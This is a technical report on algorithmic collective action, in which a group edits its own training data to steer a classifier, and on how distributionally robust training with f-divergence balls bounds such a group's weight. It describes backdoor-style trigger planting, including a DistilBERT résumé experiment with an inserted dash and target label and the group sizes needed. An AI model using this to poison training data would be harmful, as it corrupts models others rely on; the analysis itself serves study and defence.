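# Distributionally robust training, f-divergence balls and bounds on collective influence over a classifier

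## Coordinated data changes and the classifier they aim at

Algorithmic collective action is the coordinated editing of data by a group of people who want to steer a model that somebody else trains on it. For example, suppose a gig platform uses a text classifier to tag freelancers' résumés with skills. Some of the freelancers agree to insert the same small dash after every twentieth word, which no human reader will care about, and to give "software developer" as their skill wherever the platform collects labels. When the platform next trains its classifier on these résumés, the classifier may learn to associate the dash with software skills and give the tag to anybody who adds it.

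A coordinated group's influence over the classifier depends on the group's size, the mark it chose and how the platform trains the classifier. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all résumés, so one percent of the résumés carries one percent of the weight. Distributionally robust training minimises the highest average error across many reweighted versions of the data. Developers use it to protect small groups whose errors barely affect the overall average, and a few hundred résumés with an odd dash and an unexpected label are much like such a group.

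### The model of a collective

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, gave the problem the mathematical form that later papers have kept. Each person supplies one data point, a pair (x, y) of features and a label; here, a résumé and a skill. If nobody coordinated, the pairs would follow a base distribution P0. A fraction α of the people form the collective and apply an agreed rule to their pairs, which turns P0 into the collective's distribution P*. The platform observes only the mixture

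Pα = αP* + (1−α)P0

and fits a classifier f to it.

Because P* is the result of applying the rule to P0, the formula assumes that the members were a random sample of the population before they edited anything. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) call this assumption neutrality in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*. A group that recruits only among web developers would violate it. The paper shows that its own guarantees still hold if the members' original data differ somewhat from everyone else's, but that they weaken linearly with the difference.

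The collective's edit to the features is a function g, the signal, which takes a résumé x and returns g(x), the same résumé with dashes. All inputs that carry the signal make up the signal set X*. The collective also picks a target label y*. Its success is the probability that a fresh input from the base distribution, once somebody adds the signal, receives that label:

S(α) = Pr[f(g(x)) = y*], with x drawn from P0.

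So the trick is tested on new people, and a classifier that only memorised the members' own résumés would fail the test. The critical mass for a desired level of success is the smallest α at which some strategy reaches that level.

Hardt and colleagues study two strategies for planting a signal. Under the feature-label strategy, every member replaces (x, y) with (g(x), y*), regardless of the true label. People often cannot change their labels, because the platform's staff assign them or a false label would harm the member. Under the feature-only strategy, members whose label is already y* replace x with g(x), and the others leave their data unchanged.

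Mathematically, this is the same as a backdoor attack, in which an attacker plants training examples so that a trigger later produces a chosen output. Hardt and colleagues do not treat it as an attack because the members are pursuing their own legitimate interests with their own data.

### Why a rare signal wins

Two properties of the signal matter. One is its uniqueness ξ, an upper bound on the share of base data that already carries the signal, so that P0(X*) ≤ ξ. A small ξ means a rare signal. The other is the label gap. At an input x, let

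Δx = max_y P0(y|x) − P0(y*|x)

be the lead that the most probable label has over y* in the base data, and let Δ be the largest such lead anywhere on the signal set. If y* is already the favourite at x, the gap there is zero.

Suppose the platform has the best classifier possible for the mixture. This is the Bayes classifier, which outputs at every x the label with the highest probability under Pα. Take an input x in the signal set, and let the collective use the feature-label strategy. All of the collective's mass at x then carries the label y*, so y* has total mass αP*(x) + (1−α)P0(x)P0(y*|x). Any other label y has only what the base data supply, (1−α)P0(x)P0(y|x). Subtracting one from the other, y* wins at x whenever

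αP*(x) > (1−α)Δx P0(x).

The left side is the collective's mass at that input, and the right side is the base population's lead for its most common label. The whole theory is based on this pointwise comparison.

Getting from there to a bound on success takes two steps. A fresh input with the signal added has exactly the feature distribution of P*, so the failure probability 1−S is at most the P*-mass of the inputs where the comparison goes against the collective. At each of those inputs the ratio of the right side to the left side is at least one. Multiplying P*(x) by that ratio, and summing over the entire signal set, can therefore only overstate the failures. P*(x) cancels, which leaves

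1 − S ≤ ((1−α)/α) · Σ Δx P0(x) ≤ ((1−α)/α) · Δ · ξ,

where the sum runs over X*. Rearranged, this is the theorem of Hardt and colleagues for an optimal classifier:

S ≥ 1 − ((1−α)/α) · Δ · ξ.

Suppose one base résumé in a thousand already carries the signal, and take the worst case, Δ = 1. A collective of one percent is then guaranteed a success of about 90%. Solving the inequality for α shows that a collective of size Δξ/(1−S+Δξ) is large enough for success S, so the sufficient size shrinks roughly in proportion to ξ. If the signal is ten times rarer, a collective of about a tenth of a percent is enough for the same success.

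The feature-only strategy costs more. It needs the target label to have some probability p > 0 at every input in the base data, since otherwise there are places where no member may add the signal. The guarantee for an optimal classifier becomes

S ≥ 1 − ((1−p)/(pα)) · ξ.

The denominator contains p because only members with the right label now carry the signal. The factor 1−α is gone because members with other labels still supply ordinary data, so the collective no longer reduces the amount of opposing data on the signal set. With p = 0.1 and the same signal as before, the collective size that suffices for 90% success rises from 1% of the population to 9%.

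### Classifiers that are only nearly optimal

No platform has the Bayes classifier. Hardt and colleagues call a classifier ε-optimal if it is the Bayes classifier for some other distribution within total variation distance ε of the mixture. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. Their 2023 theorem allows for an ε-optimal classifier by subtracting a further ε/(1−ε) from the guarantee.

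That term is too small, because a classifier can be nearly optimal on average and still be wrong on every input in a region as small as the collective's share of the data. Suppose the collective supplies 1% of the data, its signal never occurs in the base distribution, and ε is also 1%. Relabeling slightly more than half of the collective's examples moves about 0.5% of the total mass, well within the allowance, and makes another label the most probable one on every input with the signal. The Bayes classifier for this altered distribution counts as ε-optimal and has a success rate of zero, while the 2023 formula gives a lower bound of 99%.

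A revision of the paper in August 2024 corrected the dependence on ε. The sound way to do it is to require near-optimality input by input. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, use such a definition: at each x in the signal set, the label probabilities that the classifier in effect follows lie within ε of the true ones under the mixture. The label y* then wins at x if its lead in conditional probability exceeds 2ε. The argument from the pointwise comparison goes through with this margin added, and for ε below one half it yields

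S ≥ 1 − ((1−α)/α) · ξ · (Δ+2ε)/(1−2ε),

which is also what their theorem reduces to when there is only one collective.

Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, restate Hardt's theorem with a slightly smaller last factor, ((1−ε)Δ+ε)/(1−2ε). This version follows if the classifier's error replaces a fraction ε of the label distribution at each input with something arbitrary, which is a milder disturbance than a shift of ε in total variation. However, they state it alongside the older, global definition of ε, and under that definition the example above is a counterexample to their formula as well. The total variation form is more conservative. For the one-percent collective with ξ = 0.001 and Δ = 1, an ε of 0.1 lowers the guarantee from 90% to about 85% under the total variation form and to 88% under theirs.

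The input-by-input assumption is strong because it requires the classifier to be nearly right on the very inputs it has seen the fewest examples of, and good overall accuracy is no evidence of that. Battiloro and colleagues returned to a global notion of error in their 2026 paper. Under that notion, the collective's mass at each signal-carrying input has to exceed the opposition by at least ε/(1−ε). Unless the base data already favour y* on the signal, a collective smaller than that has no guarantee.

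### The résumé experiment

The freelancers in the opening example come from the experiment in the 2023 paper. Hardt and colleagues took 29,783 résumés from a large freelancing platform and used 25,000 of them to fine-tune DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to tag each résumé with up to ten software and IT skills. After five passes over the training data, the model was about 97% accurate, counted label by label. The researchers then inserted a small dash, an otherwise unused symbol, after every twentieth word in a random fraction of the training résumés, trained again, and put the dash into all the test résumés to measure how often the model predicted the target skill. They did more than 2,000 training runs, varying the size of the collective and using three target skills.

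When the collective could also change the labels, success was nearly perfect with fewer than 100 altered résumés, less than 0.4% of the training set. The feature-only strategy needed around 10% of the résumés in the target class. That is about 1% of the whole set for database administrators, who made up 11% of the data, and about 5% for software developers, who made up half. Even then, the target skill appeared among the model's predictions but was not reliably the top one. Hardt and colleagues suspected that the constant p was too small, meaning that many résumés left almost no doubt about their label. When they tested this by giving a fraction of the training data random labels, the success rate for the top prediction rose sharply.

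Two further results agree with the theory. Placing the dash after every tenth word or every fiftieth made little difference, as expected if only the signal's rarity matters. Training the classifier for fewer passes over the data made it both worse and harder to steer.

A symbol that nobody else uses has a ξ of practically zero, so for an optimal classifier the theorem predicts complete success at any positive α. The collective actually needed dozens of résumés, and this threshold must therefore reflect the limits of real training on a finite sample, which the theorem accounts for only through the parameter ε. The experiment supports the theory's account of what helps and hinders a collective, but it is weaker support for any particular number, especially since it used one dataset and one small model.

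It also assumed that every member followed instructions correctly. Karan and colleagues repeated the résumé task with members who misunderstood their instructions, some inserting a wrong character and others putting the right one in arbitrary places. In the worst settings, success fell from nearly 100% to under 60%. A collective of 0.25% in which 10% of members made mistakes did better than a collective of 0.5% in which 40% made mistakes.

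### What a lower bound is good for

The theorems above all give lower bounds on success, which tell an organiser what the group can count on before anyone takes part. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) seeks lower bounds for this reason, and derives one that a collective can compute from its own data. A guaranteed success rate can also imply a financial gain. In a simple model from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023), a favourable prediction from the platform adds β to the expected revenue of whatever a member offers, and the signal costs nothing. Members then gain at least S(α)β on average, which is at least β/2 when ξ is at most α/2. For recruitment, suppose taking part costs c, and outsiders enjoy a fraction γ of the benefit without joining. Hardt and colleagues calculate that joining is worthwhile once S(α) exceeds c/(1−γ), so a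 lower bound on S gives a size at which the collective can sustain itself.

By contrast, a small lower bound does not reassure a developer, because the true success rate may be far higher. Suppose a tenth of the base résumés already carry the mark, all of them copies of one stock template with a firmly established label, and a collective of 5% adopts the mark. With Δ = 1 the formula gives 1 − 19 × 0.1, which is negative, so the collective has no guarantee. Yet against an optimal classifier it fails only on the template. Marking the résumés of the other nine tenths of the population makes them unlike any in the base data, so the collective succeeds on all of these and its true success rate is 90%.

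The developer needs an upper bound on success. The pointwise comparison gives one when the signal is known, because it is exact for the Bayes classifier, so apart from ties, the classifier predicts y* at x if and only if the inequality holds. Suppose the rule turns every member's résumé into the same text. Success is then zero when α/(1−α) is below Δ times the share of base data with that text, and one when it is above.

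But the collective can choose a signal that the base data do not contain. The right side of the comparison is then zero, and the collective wins at any size. So against an optimal classifier, no upper bound below one holds for every signal. A developer who wants a bound has to look elsewhere, for instance at how far the actual training departs from the optimum, how much weight it gives the collective's examples, or how much the collective can damage predictions on inputs without the signal.

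### Average loss and worst-case loss

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary method of training, picks the parameters θ with the smallest average loss over the observed data. The developer chooses the loss ℓ(θ; z), which measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on an example z. Every example has the same weight, so the collective's share of the objective is exactly α. If the loss counts errors and the model can represent any function from inputs to labels, the minimiser on the full mixture is the Bayes classifier and the theorem applies with ε = 0. For more restricted models, Hardt and colleagues have a separate result in which the collective's share plays the same role. When the loss is convex in θ, the collective can move the model to parameters θ* of its choosing if its average gradient at θ*, weighted by α, cancels the base population's, weighted by 1−α. A share of a/(a+b)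 is sufficient, where a and b are the lengths of the base gradient and the collective's gradient at θ*. A small group is therefore enough when the base gradient is much smaller than the collective's.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the average by a worst case. The developer fixes a set of distributions Q near the observed one, P, and picks the θ that minimises the largest expected loss over the set:

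minimise over θ: sup over Q of E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)].

If the developer knows which subpopulations matter, the set can consist of all mixtures of those groups, and the objective is then the loss of the worst-off group. Often nobody has recorded the groups, and a common choice is then an f-divergence ball, the set of all reweightings Q of P for which a measure of unevenness, Df(Q‖P), is at most a radius δ. Q can change the weights of examples in the data but cannot add new ones. *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* (Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues, 2024) combines this objective with Hardt's model of a collective. It starts from the point that α is no longer the right measure of a collective's strength once examples carry different weights. For a given model, the worst Q puts extra weight on the examples with the highest loss, and until the classifier learns the signal, the collective's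 résumés are likely to be among them.

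## What an f-divergence ball lets a learner reweight

The extra weight that the worst Q can put on high-loss examples depends on the divergence and the radius. Together they constrain the density ratio r(z), the weight of example z under Q divided by its weight under P. An example with r = 3 counts three times as much as it did in the original data. Because the total weight stays at one, r averages one under P.

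An f-divergence measures how far r strays from one:

Df(Q‖P) = E_P[f(r)],

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The divergence is zero when Q equals P, and by Jensen's inequality it is never negative. Common choices of f are:

- Total variation, f(t) = |t−1|/2, which is the share of the weight that moves from some examples to others.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL), f(t) = t log t, which is the average of log r under Q.
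- χ², f(t) = (t−1)², which is the variance of r under P.

Suppose ten résumés have equal weight, and a learner raises one from 10% to 20% by lowering the other nine equally. The ratio of new to old weight is 2 for that résumé and 8/9 for the others. This change has a total variation of 0.1, a KL divergence of about 0.04 and a χ² divergence of about 0.11. A radius therefore means little unless the divergence is specified.

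The χ² radius depends on how the divergence is scaled. The two main sources for what follows are *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) and *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020). Both put a factor of ½ in front of the χ² divergence, which this report omits, so a radius of 0.25 in those papers is a radius of 0.5 here.

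### No new examples

Q cannot add examples. Formally, Q must be absolutely continuous with respect to P, written Q ≪ P, which means that anything with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. When P is a dataset of n examples, Q is a list of n weights.

For KL and χ², any Q at a finite divergence from P already satisfies Q ≪ P. Suppose Q puts 1% of its weight on an example whose weight under P is tiny. As the weight under P shrinks to zero, r goes to infinity, and f(r) grows faster than r, so the divergence becomes infinite. For total variation, f grows only linearly, and moving 1% of the weight to a new example adds only 0.01 to the divergence. A total variation ball therefore excludes new examples only because its definition requires Q ≪ P.

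The rule applies to examples together with their labels, so if every résumé with the planted dash is labelled "software developer", no Q in the ball contains a dash résumé with another label. Reweighting can make the association more or less common in the training data, but it cannot add counterexamples. If the same résumé text occurs with two labels, Q can favour one of them and so change the most probable label for that text.

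### The dual form

Finding the worst Q means choosing a weight r for each example to maximise E_P[rℓ], where ℓ is the example's loss under a fixed model, subject to r ≥ 0, E_P[r] = 1 and E_P[f(r)] ≤ δ. A standard duality argument reduces the problem from one unknown per example to two unknowns in total.

Choose any number η and any λ > 0. For every r that meets the constraints,

E_P[rℓ] ≤ E_P[rℓ] − η(E_P[r] − 1) + λ(δ − E_P[f(r)]),

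because the η term is zero and the λ term is not negative. Rearranging the right side gives

η + λδ + E_P[r(ℓ−η) − λf(r)].

The constraints no longer tie the examples together, so one can choose the best r for each example separately. Define the conjugate of f as f*(s) = sup over t ≥ 0 of {st − f(t)}. The largest possible value of r(ℓ−η) − λf(r) is then λf*((ℓ−η)/λ). This gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss for every choice of η and λ, and the lowest of these bounds is exact:

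sup over Q of E_Q[ℓ] = inf over η and λ ≥ 0 of { η + λδ + λE_P[f*((ℓ−η)/λ)] },

where the last term takes its limiting value at λ = 0. Equality holds because the objective is linear in r, the constraints are convex, and r = 1 satisfies the divergence constraint with room to spare. Duchi and Namkoong take this result from earlier work by Ben-Tal and colleagues and by Shapiro.

The same calculation gives the worst-case weights. The ratio r for an example is the t that attains the supremum in f* at s = (ℓ−η)/λ. It depends on the example only through its loss, and a higher loss never gives a lower ratio. Robust training is sensitive to outliers because the ratio doesn't depend on why the loss is high.

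For KL, the expression st − t log t is largest at t = exp(s−1). Once the weights average one, this becomes

r = exp(ℓ/λ) / E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)].

When an example's loss rises by λ, its weight grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. A small radius corresponds to a large λ and nearly even weights. Every example keeps some weight. Because KL weights grow exponentially with the loss, a heavy tail of losses can make the worst case infinite. As Duchi and Namkoong point out, this happens at any positive radius if the loss has no finite exponential moment under P.

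For χ², it is easier to use f(t) = t² − 1. This differs from (t−1)² by 2(t−1), which averages zero, so the divergence is the same. The maximum of st − t² + 1 over t ≥ 0 is at t = s/2 when s is positive and at t = 0 otherwise. Hence

r = (ℓ−η)+ / (2λ),

where (a)+ means a if a is positive and zero if it is not. The number η acts as a threshold. Examples with losses below it get no weight, and above it the weight grows in proportion to the excess. Minimising over λ leaves a formula with a single unknown:

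robust loss = inf over η of { η + √(1+δ) · √(E_P[(ℓ−η)+²]) }.

The worst case under total variation is cruder. It moves a share δ of the weight from the examples with the lowest losses to those with the highest loss.

### CVaR as a cap on every weight

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) fits the same scheme with an unusual f, which is zero for t between 0 and 1/κ and infinite above 1/κ. A reweighting that multiplies no example's weight by more than 1/κ costs nothing, and the ball excludes every other reweighting. The radius δ no longer matters. The conjugate is f*(s) = (s)+/κ, and the dual form becomes

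CVaR = inf over η of { η + E_P[(ℓ−η)+]/κ }.

The best η is the loss threshold that separates the worst fraction κ of the data from the rest. Examples above it get the maximum ratio, 1/κ, and examples below it get zero. With 1,000 résumés and κ = 0.05, the 50 résumés with the highest losses each get 20 times their original weight, and the other 950 get none. If κn is not a whole number, the résumé with the next-highest loss gets the remaining weight.

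Duchi and Namkoong derive CVaR as a limit of the Cressie–Read family, a series of divergences with a power k. The χ² divergence, with their factor of ½, is the case k = 2, and KL is the limit as k approaches 1. For k > 1, a ball of radius ρ in this family consists of the reweightings with

(E_P[r^k])^(1/k) ≤ (1 + k(k−1)ρ)^(1/k).

As k grows, the left side approaches the largest value of r in the data. If ρ grows with k so that the right side stays at 1/κ, the limit is exactly the CVaR cap. If ρ is fixed instead, the right side falls to one and the ball shrinks to P alone.

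### Small radii and the variance of the loss

For the χ² ball there is a shortcut that avoids the dual. Let m and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the loss under P. Since r averages one,

E_Q[ℓ] − m = E_P[(r−1)(ℓ−m)] ≤ √δ · σ,

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that the variance of r is at most δ. The bound is attained when r − 1 is proportional to ℓ − m, that is, when

r = 1 + √δ · (ℓ−m)/σ.

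These are legitimate weights as long as none of them is negative, which requires √δ · (m − smallest loss) ≤ σ. In that case

robust loss = m + √(δ · variance of the loss).

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, prove this expansion and use it to explain why the training favours the model with more even losses when two models have the same average loss. When some weights would be negative, the formula is still an upper bound.

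Other divergences behave the same way at small radii if f is smooth at 1. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that their worst-case weights also become linear in ℓ − m. The added term is then approximately √(2δ · variance / f″(1)). The curvature f″(1) is 2 for χ² and 1 for KL, so a KL ball has about the same effect as a χ² ball with twice the radius. The approximation does not apply to CVaR or total variation, which have no such curvature.

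### A worked example

Suppose the developer uses a χ² ball with δ = 0.5, and a model has a loss of 0.1 on nine of the ten résumés and 2.0 on the tenth. The mean loss is 0.29 and the standard deviation is 0.57.

The tenth résumé's loss is three standard deviations above the mean, so its ratio is 1 + 3√0.5, or about 3.12. Its share of the weight rises from 10% to about 31%. The other nine losses are a third of a standard deviation below the mean, so each résumé's share falls from 10% to about 7.6%. As a check, the variance of the ratios is 0.1 × 2.12² + 0.9 × 0.236², which is 0.5. No weight is negative, so the variance formula is exact and gives a robust loss of 0.29 + √0.5 × 0.57, or about 0.69. In the dual form, the threshold η is about −0.52, well below the smallest loss, so every résumé keeps some weight.

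Other uncertainty sets give the same résumé quite different shares:

| Uncertainty set | Share of the tenth résumé | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| P alone (average loss) | 10% | 0.29 |
| χ², δ = 0.5 | 31% | 0.69 |
| KL, δ = 0.5 | 50% | 1.04 |
| CVaR, κ = 0.2 | 50% | 1.05 |
| Total variation, δ = 0.5 | 60% | 1.24 |

Halving the KL radius to 0.25, as the small-radius rule suggests, lowers the share to 36%. This is closer to the χ² result but still above it, because the rule is accurate only for smaller radii.

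### From weights to training steps

The calculation so far assumes a fixed model. During training, the developer needs the gradient of the robust loss with respect to the parameters θ. This is the average gradient under the worst-case weights, E_Q[∇ℓ], so a step of robust training is an ordinary gradient step on reweighted data. The weights change with the model, and an example loses its extra weight once the model has learned to predict it.

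Computing every loss before every step takes a lot of computation on a large dataset. Levy and colleagues instead draw a small random batch and find the worst-case weights within it. The batch estimate is too low on average, since the reweighting can use only the examples in the batch. In their experiments with linear classifiers on digit images and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this bias had a fairly small effect on the final objective for almost all batch sizes above 10, except with the χ² ball on the digits.

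Developers can also fix λ and leave the radius free. The inner problem is then to maximise E_Q[ℓ] − λDf(Q‖P) over Q, and the weights have the same form as before. The radius can vary during training, but it is bounded. Choosing Q = P would give the average loss with no penalty, so the worst Q must raise the expected loss by at least λDf(Q‖P). If the losses all lie within a range of width B, the expected loss can rise by at most B, so Df(Q‖P) is at most B/λ. A bound that holds for a ball of radius B/λ therefore also covers training with a penalty.

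### Moving points and reweighting known groups

The distance that defines a Wasserstein ball is the lowest average cost of turning one distribution, P, into another, Q. The developer chooses the cost c(z, z′) of changing example z into z′. Suppose a dataset of résumés contains no dashes, and a second dataset adds one dash to each résumé. The second dataset is at infinite KL and χ² divergence from the first because it contains only texts that the first lacks. If the cost is the number of edited characters, the Wasserstein distance between them is one character per résumé.

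The two kinds of ball can also affect a group's weight very differently. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, consider models that score an input by a weighted sum of its features, with a convex loss that changes at a bounded rate as the score changes. For these models, training over a Wasserstein ball is equivalent to minimising the ordinary average loss plus a penalty on the size of the feature weights, so a collective's share of that average is still α, as in ERM. This equivalence is specific to such models. Duchi and Namkoong note that Wasserstein problems are generally hard to compute, whereas f-divergence problems remain manageable on large datasets.

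Unlike an f-divergence ball, group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-off group, needs a list of groups and a record of who belongs to each. It changes only the groups' total weights, so examples within a group keep their relative weights. Any listed group, however small, can receive all of the weight. But a collective that makes up 1% of every listed group stays at 1% however the groups are weighted.

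An f-divergence ball needs no list of groups, and a large enough one covers every group above a given size. Shifting all the weight to a group that makes up a fraction κ of the data requires r = 1/κ inside the group and r = 0 outside, which gives a χ² divergence of 1/κ − 1. A ball with that radius also contains every reweighting that CVaR allows at level κ, since r ≤ 1/κ implies E_P[r²] ≤ 1/κ. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) also show in *DORO* that χ² training can protect unlisted groups, but they set the radius at (1/κ − 1)². For a group that makes up 10% of the data, their radius is 81, although a radius of 9 is enough.

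In a simple case worked out by Duchi and Namkoong, the unlabelled approach reaches the same answer as group DRO. The data come from several groups with different centres and the same Gaussian noise, and the task is to pick one point with a small squared distance to the data. As κ goes to zero, the CVaR solution moves from the overall average to the point that minimises the distance to the farthest centre. With 99% of the data centred at 0 and 1% at 10, it moves from 0.1 to 5.

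## How large a collective can become inside the ball

Suppose ten of 1,000 résumés carry the planted dash, and a learner gives each of them a weight of 5 and every other résumé a weight of 1. The weights add up to 50 + 990 = 1,040, so the ten résumés hold 50/1,040 of the total, or 4.8%, compared with 1% in ordinary training.

Ben-Dov and colleagues call this share the effective collective size. If an example (x, y) has weight w(x, y), the effective size b is

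b = α · E_P*[w] / E_Pα[w],

which is α times the ratio of the members' average weight to the overall average. For the density ratio r of a distribution Q in the ball, the overall average is one, so b = α · E_P*[r].

The reweighted data are still a mixture of a collective part, with share b, and a base part, with share 1−b, but reweighting can also change the distribution within each part. If a learner raises the weight of only those members' résumés whose planted label is most surprising, the collective's share grows and its composition changes. Therefore b alone does not determine what the classifier predicts.

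### A mixture that the ball contains

Proposition 3.1 of Ben-Dov and colleagues concerns the f-divergence ball of radius δ around the observed mixture Pα. It states that the ball contains a mixture bP* + (1−b)P0 with

b = α + δ/Df(P*‖Pα).

The proof starts from Pα and replaces a fraction u of it with the collective's distribution P*, which gives uP* + (1−u)Pα. Pα already contains a share α of P*, so the collective's proportion in the new mixture is α + (1−α)u.

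The next step is to find out how large u can be. Because f is convex, the divergence of a blend from Pα is at most the same blend of the divergences of its two ingredients. One ingredient is Pα itself, whose divergence is zero. Hence

Df(uP* + (1−u)Pα ‖ Pα) ≤ u · Df(P*‖Pα),

and the new mixture lies in the ball whenever u ≤ δ/Df(P*‖Pα). Putting the largest such u into α + (1−α)u gives α + (1−α)δ/Df(P*‖Pα), which is smaller than the proposition's value by a factor of 1−α in the second term.

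The proof in the paper's appendix removes this factor with a second use of convexity. It splits Pα into its two parts, αP* and (1−α)P0, and concludes that

Df(P*‖Pα) ≤ (1−α) · Df(P*‖Pα).

This can't be right, since no positive finite number is smaller than a fraction of itself. Convexity actually gives Df(P*‖P0) on the right-hand side.

The mistake makes the proposition false as stated. Suppose a tenth of the résumés come from the collective, all of them carry a dash that nobody else uses, and the learner uses a total variation ball of radius δ = 0.1. Because the two groups' data do not overlap, Df(P*‖Pα) for total variation is 1−α = 0.9. The proposition therefore implies that the ball contains a mixture with a collective share of 0.1 + 0.1/0.9, or about 21.1%. But no distribution in the ball can raise the probability of any event by more than 0.1. A résumé has the dash with probability 0.1,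 so no distribution in the ball gives the collective more than 20%.

The repair is to keep the factor. The ball contains a mixture whose collective proportion is at least

α + (1−α)δ/Df(P*‖Pα), which is at least α + δ/Df(P*‖P0).

The second inequality uses the corrected convexity step, Df(P*‖Pα) ≤ (1−α)Df(P*‖P0). So the original formula becomes correct if one measures the divergence from the base distribution P0 instead of the observed mixture Pα. Both expressions need a cap at one, because a ball with δ ≥ Df(P*‖Pα) contains P*.

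In the example, both repaired expressions give exactly 20%. But for KL and χ², the version with P0 gives a collective with a unique signal no guaranteed increase, because Df(P*‖P0) is then infinite. The version with Pα still works because the observed mixture always contains the collective's data.

The correction hardly changes the numbers for a small collective, because the original overstates the increase by a factor of 1/(1−α), or about 1% when α is 1%. Ben-Dov and colleagues' qualitative conclusion that a wide enough ball includes a mixture with a larger collective still holds. But a developer who wants to limit the collective's influence needs to know the largest share the collective can have within the ball, and even the corrected proposition shows only that some larger share is possible.

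### The largest possible share

The following upper bound does not come from Ben-Dov and colleagues, but it is short to derive. Take any Q in the ball and let b be the collective's share under it. By the definition of b, the ratio r averages b/α over the members' examples and (1−b)/(1−α) over everyone else's. Now split the divergence into these two groups:

Df(Q‖Pα) = α · E_P*[f(r)] + (1−α) · E_P0[f(r)].

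By Jensen's inequality, the average of f(r) within a group is at least f of the group's average ratio. Since the left side is at most δ,

αf(b/α) + (1−α)f((1−b)/(1−α)) ≤ δ.

The left side is the divergence between two coin flips that land on "member" with probabilities b and α. The inequality is a case of the data-processing inequality: discarding information, here everything except membership, never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. For the divergences considered here, the left side grows as b rises above α, so the inequality sets a maximum for the collective's share b.

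The maximum is exact if the learner can give every member's examples the ratio b/α and all other examples the ratio (1−b)/(1−α). Members' examples must therefore be distinguishable from the rest, because weights depend on the examples and not on who submitted them. It is enough if all members use a dash in their examples and nobody else does.

For χ² the left side is (b−α)²/(α(1−α)), and for total variation it is the distance between b and α. For CVaR the cap on every ratio limits the average ratio directly. The largest shares, each capped at one, are therefore:

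- χ²: α + √(δα(1−α)).
- Total variation: α + δ.
- CVaR: α/κ.

KL has no such closed form, but one can solve b log(b/α) + (1−b) log((1−b)/(1−α)) = δ numerically. The table gives the maximum for three collective sizes when membership is readable. The last column shows the share that the repaired proposition guarantees for the 1% collective.

| Uncertainty set | α = 0.1% | α = 1% | α = 10% | Repaired proposition, α = 1% |
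|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ², δ = 0.1 | 1.1% | 4.1% | 19.5% | 1.1% |
| χ², δ = 1 | 3.3% | 10.9% | 40% | 2% |
| KL, δ = 0.1 | 3.7% | 8.1% | 25.7% | 3.1% |
| KL, δ = 1 | 22.1% | 35.7% | 68.9% | 22.5% |
| Total variation, δ = 0.1 | 10.1% | 11% | 20% | 11% |
| CVaR, κ = 0.1 | 1% | 10% | 100% | 1% |

The maximum weight a small collective can receive depends heavily on the set. CVaR multiplies every collective's share by at most the same number, so a collective a hundred times smaller has a maximum a hundred times smaller. Under χ², the maximum is roughly proportional to the square root of α, so the same collective has a maximum about ten times smaller. Total variation can add the same amount to any collective's share. A single résumé among 10,000 can receive at most 0.1% of the weight under CVaR with κ = 0.1. With δ = 0.1, the maximum is about 0.33% under χ², 2.3% under KL and 10% under total variation.

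A developer can also start from an acceptable share and solve for the radius. To keep a collective of 1% from exceeding a 5% share, the radius can be at most about 0.16 for χ², 0.041 for KL and 0.04 for total variation. For CVaR, κ has to be at least 0.2.

### Why the repaired proposition is loose

When the two groups' data do not overlap, the χ² divergence of P* from Pα is (1−α)/α, and the repaired proposition guarantees the collective a share of only α(1+δ). For a collective of 1% and δ = 0.1, the guaranteed share is 1.1%, although the ball contains a mixture in which the collective's share is 4.1%.

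The loss comes from the first use of convexity, which was valid. It bounds the divergence of uP* + (1−u)Pα by a straight line in u. The χ² divergence actually grows with the square of u and stays far below the line while u is small:

χ²(uP* + (1−u)Pα ‖ Pα) = u² · χ²(P*‖Pα).

The largest u in the ball is therefore √(δ/χ²(P*‖Pα)), which is much larger than the ratio δ/χ²(P*‖Pα) when that ratio is small. With this value of u, the proof gives α + √(δα(1−α)), which equals the upper bound.

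This also explains why the original proposition usually holds for χ² even though its proof is faulty. The mixture it describes lies in a χ² ball as long as the exact u is at most 1−α. For a collective of 1%, this condition fails only when the ball is nearly large enough to give the collective all the weight. Total variation has no such margin, because the straight line is exact there.

The repaired proposition does not help with CVaR when α is below κ. Giving all the weight to the collective would require a ratio of 1/α, which exceeds the cap of 1/κ, so Df(P*‖Pα) is infinite and the formula returns α. Ben-Dov and colleagues nevertheless cite the proposition to explain how CVaR training behaves in one of their experiments. They are right to expect that the set contains a stronger collective, but this follows from the cap on the ratios, not from the formula.

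### Comparing sets that protect the same groups

Equal radii are not comparable across divergences, so it is fairer to compare sets that give the same protection. Suppose the developer wants the set to cover every group that makes up 10% of the data, meaning that for each such group, the set includes the distribution that spreads all the weight evenly over its members. For each divergence, the smallest radius that achieves this determines how much weight a collective of 1% can receive.

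| Uncertainty set | Setting that covers every group of 10% | Largest share for a collective of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | κ = 0.1 | 10% |
| χ² | δ = 9 | 31% |
| KL | δ = log 10, about 2.3 | 64% |
| Total variation | δ = 0.9 | 91% |

No uncertainty set can do better than CVaR by this standard. Some groups that make up 10% of the data contain the entire collective, such as the members' résumés plus any others that amount to 9% of the data. A set that covers such a group contains a distribution in which the collective has a tenth of the weight. The same argument works for any κ larger than α, so any set that protects every group of size κ allows the collective a share of at least α/κ.

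χ², KL and total variation exceed this minimum because they limit only a total or an average over all examples. They let a learner save on most of the data and spend the whole allowance on a very small group. To get below α/κ, a developer has to give up protection for some groups of size κ, which requires a way to decide which groups deserve it.

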